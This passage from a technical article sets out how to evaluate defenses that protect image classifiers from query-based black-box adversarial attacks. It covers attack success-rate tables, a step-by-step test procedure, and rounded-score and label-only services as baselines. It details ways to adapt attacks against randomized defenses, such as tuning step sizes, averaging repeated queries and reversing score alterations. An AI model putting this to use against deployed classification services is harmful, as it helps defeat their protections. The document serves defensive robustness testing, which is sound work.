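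But the best attack on an undefended network may not be the best one on a defended network. Dashtbani and colleagues also limited the Euclidean length of the change on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with these success rates:

| Defense | Square | Bandit | ZO-signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 27.8% | 73.7% | 91.5% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 12.3% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

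All three attacks defeat the undefended network, but an evaluator who ran only Square Attack would conclude that both defenses work well. A fair test therefore needs at least one random-search attack and one attack that estimates gradients. An attack that changes only a few pixels, such as BruSLe, is also useful. BruSLe succeeded on 79.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures under RLS with the wide range when it could alter 30 pixels per picture.

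### A test procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a badly chosen attack step can make averaging look useless, as it did for NES.

1. **Fix the budgets and the success rule.** Use at least 1,000 pictures that the undefended network classifies correctly, which gives a margin of error of about three points. Set limits on both the largest pixel change and the Euclidean length. Allow 10,000 queries, count every repeat, and report the success rate at several points along the way. A short test can mislead badly. With the Euclidean limit, Bandit succeeded on 6.7% of ImageNet pictures under RLS in Javeri and colleagues' test with 1,000 queries, and on 67.8% in Dashtbani and colleagues' test with 10,000. Run randomized attacks with several seeds. Fu and colleagues ran each of their experiments once.

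2. **Tune the attack step.** For gradient estimators, try steps from the default up to at least the size of the defense noise, and for Square Attack try larger first squares. Do this on separate pictures, then keep the best setting for each combination of attack and defense. Use the undefended network as a check that larger steps haven't ruined the attack itself.

3. **Average repeated answers.** Increase the number of repeats until the success rate falls. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests of input noise, stopping at ten would have been too early. For deterministic defenses, average slightly altered copies of the picture instead.

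4. **Reverse direction.** Try several lengths for the run of failures that triggers each switch. If the designer has published a formula for the altered scores, first try to cancel the alteration by calculation, as the earlier formulas do for Dashed Line Defense and RLS.

5. **Run a label-only attack.** HopSkipJump is suitable if the labels never change at random, and PopSkipJump if they do. For a label-preserving defense, it is enough to attack the undefended network.

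6. **Report the worst result.** Include the unmodified attacks in the comparison, since an adaptation can make an attack weaker. Give the highest success rate of any single attack, and also the share of pictures on which at least one attack succeeded. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of the pictures, together they may cover anything from 40% to 80%. The combined figure assumes an attacker who can afford all the attacks, so state the total number of queries. Recheck each success with fresh queries before combining the results, because lucky errors add up across attacks.

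7. **Run the same attacks on two simpler services.** One returns only the label, and the other returns rounded scores.

### Labels and rounded scores as baselines

The three groups that published defenses in 2026 compare them with other defenses, but not with either of these services. Both services cost almost nothing to run, need no access to the network's weights and always give the same answer for the same picture.

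No label-preserving defense can protect better than withholding the scores, so the only reason to use one is the scores it returns. The scores from RLS in the wide range do not justify using it. A labels-only service could publish its overall accuracy, for instance "correct on 95.5% of test pictures". It would then have a lower calibration error than any defense in the earlier table, though it could not flag doubtful pictures.

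For defenses that randomize labels, the result of the comparison is hard to predict. The operator should test three versions: noise with scores, labels without noise, and labels with noise. If labels without noise do as well as noise with scores, the noise is reducing accuracy for no benefit.

Rounding keeps more of the information. At two decimals, each score changes by at most 0.005, so with ten classes the Euclidean distance between the original and rounded scores is at most 0.016. Every defense in the earlier table has a higher average distance. The service should return the label separately, because rounding can produce a tie between the top two classes.

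Rounding hides small score changes from an attacker but leaves large ones visible. If an attack step changes a score by 0.002, the rounded score changes in about 20% of cases at two decimals and 2% at one decimal. If a picture's top score is above 0.995, nearby pictures also round to 1.00, so the attacker has no direction to follow at first. The large square that lowered the cat's score from 0.574 to 0.529 would still show up at one decimal, as a drop from 0.6 to 0.5.

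An attacker can respond by taking larger steps, or by averaging the rounded scores of slightly altered copies to recover some of the lost digits. The protection from rounding alone may therefore be small, and it has to be measured. A new defense should at least stop more attacks than rounding does for the same loss of useful information. If customers use the score only to decide whether a person should look at the picture, the operator can round further and return the label with a single low-confidence flag.
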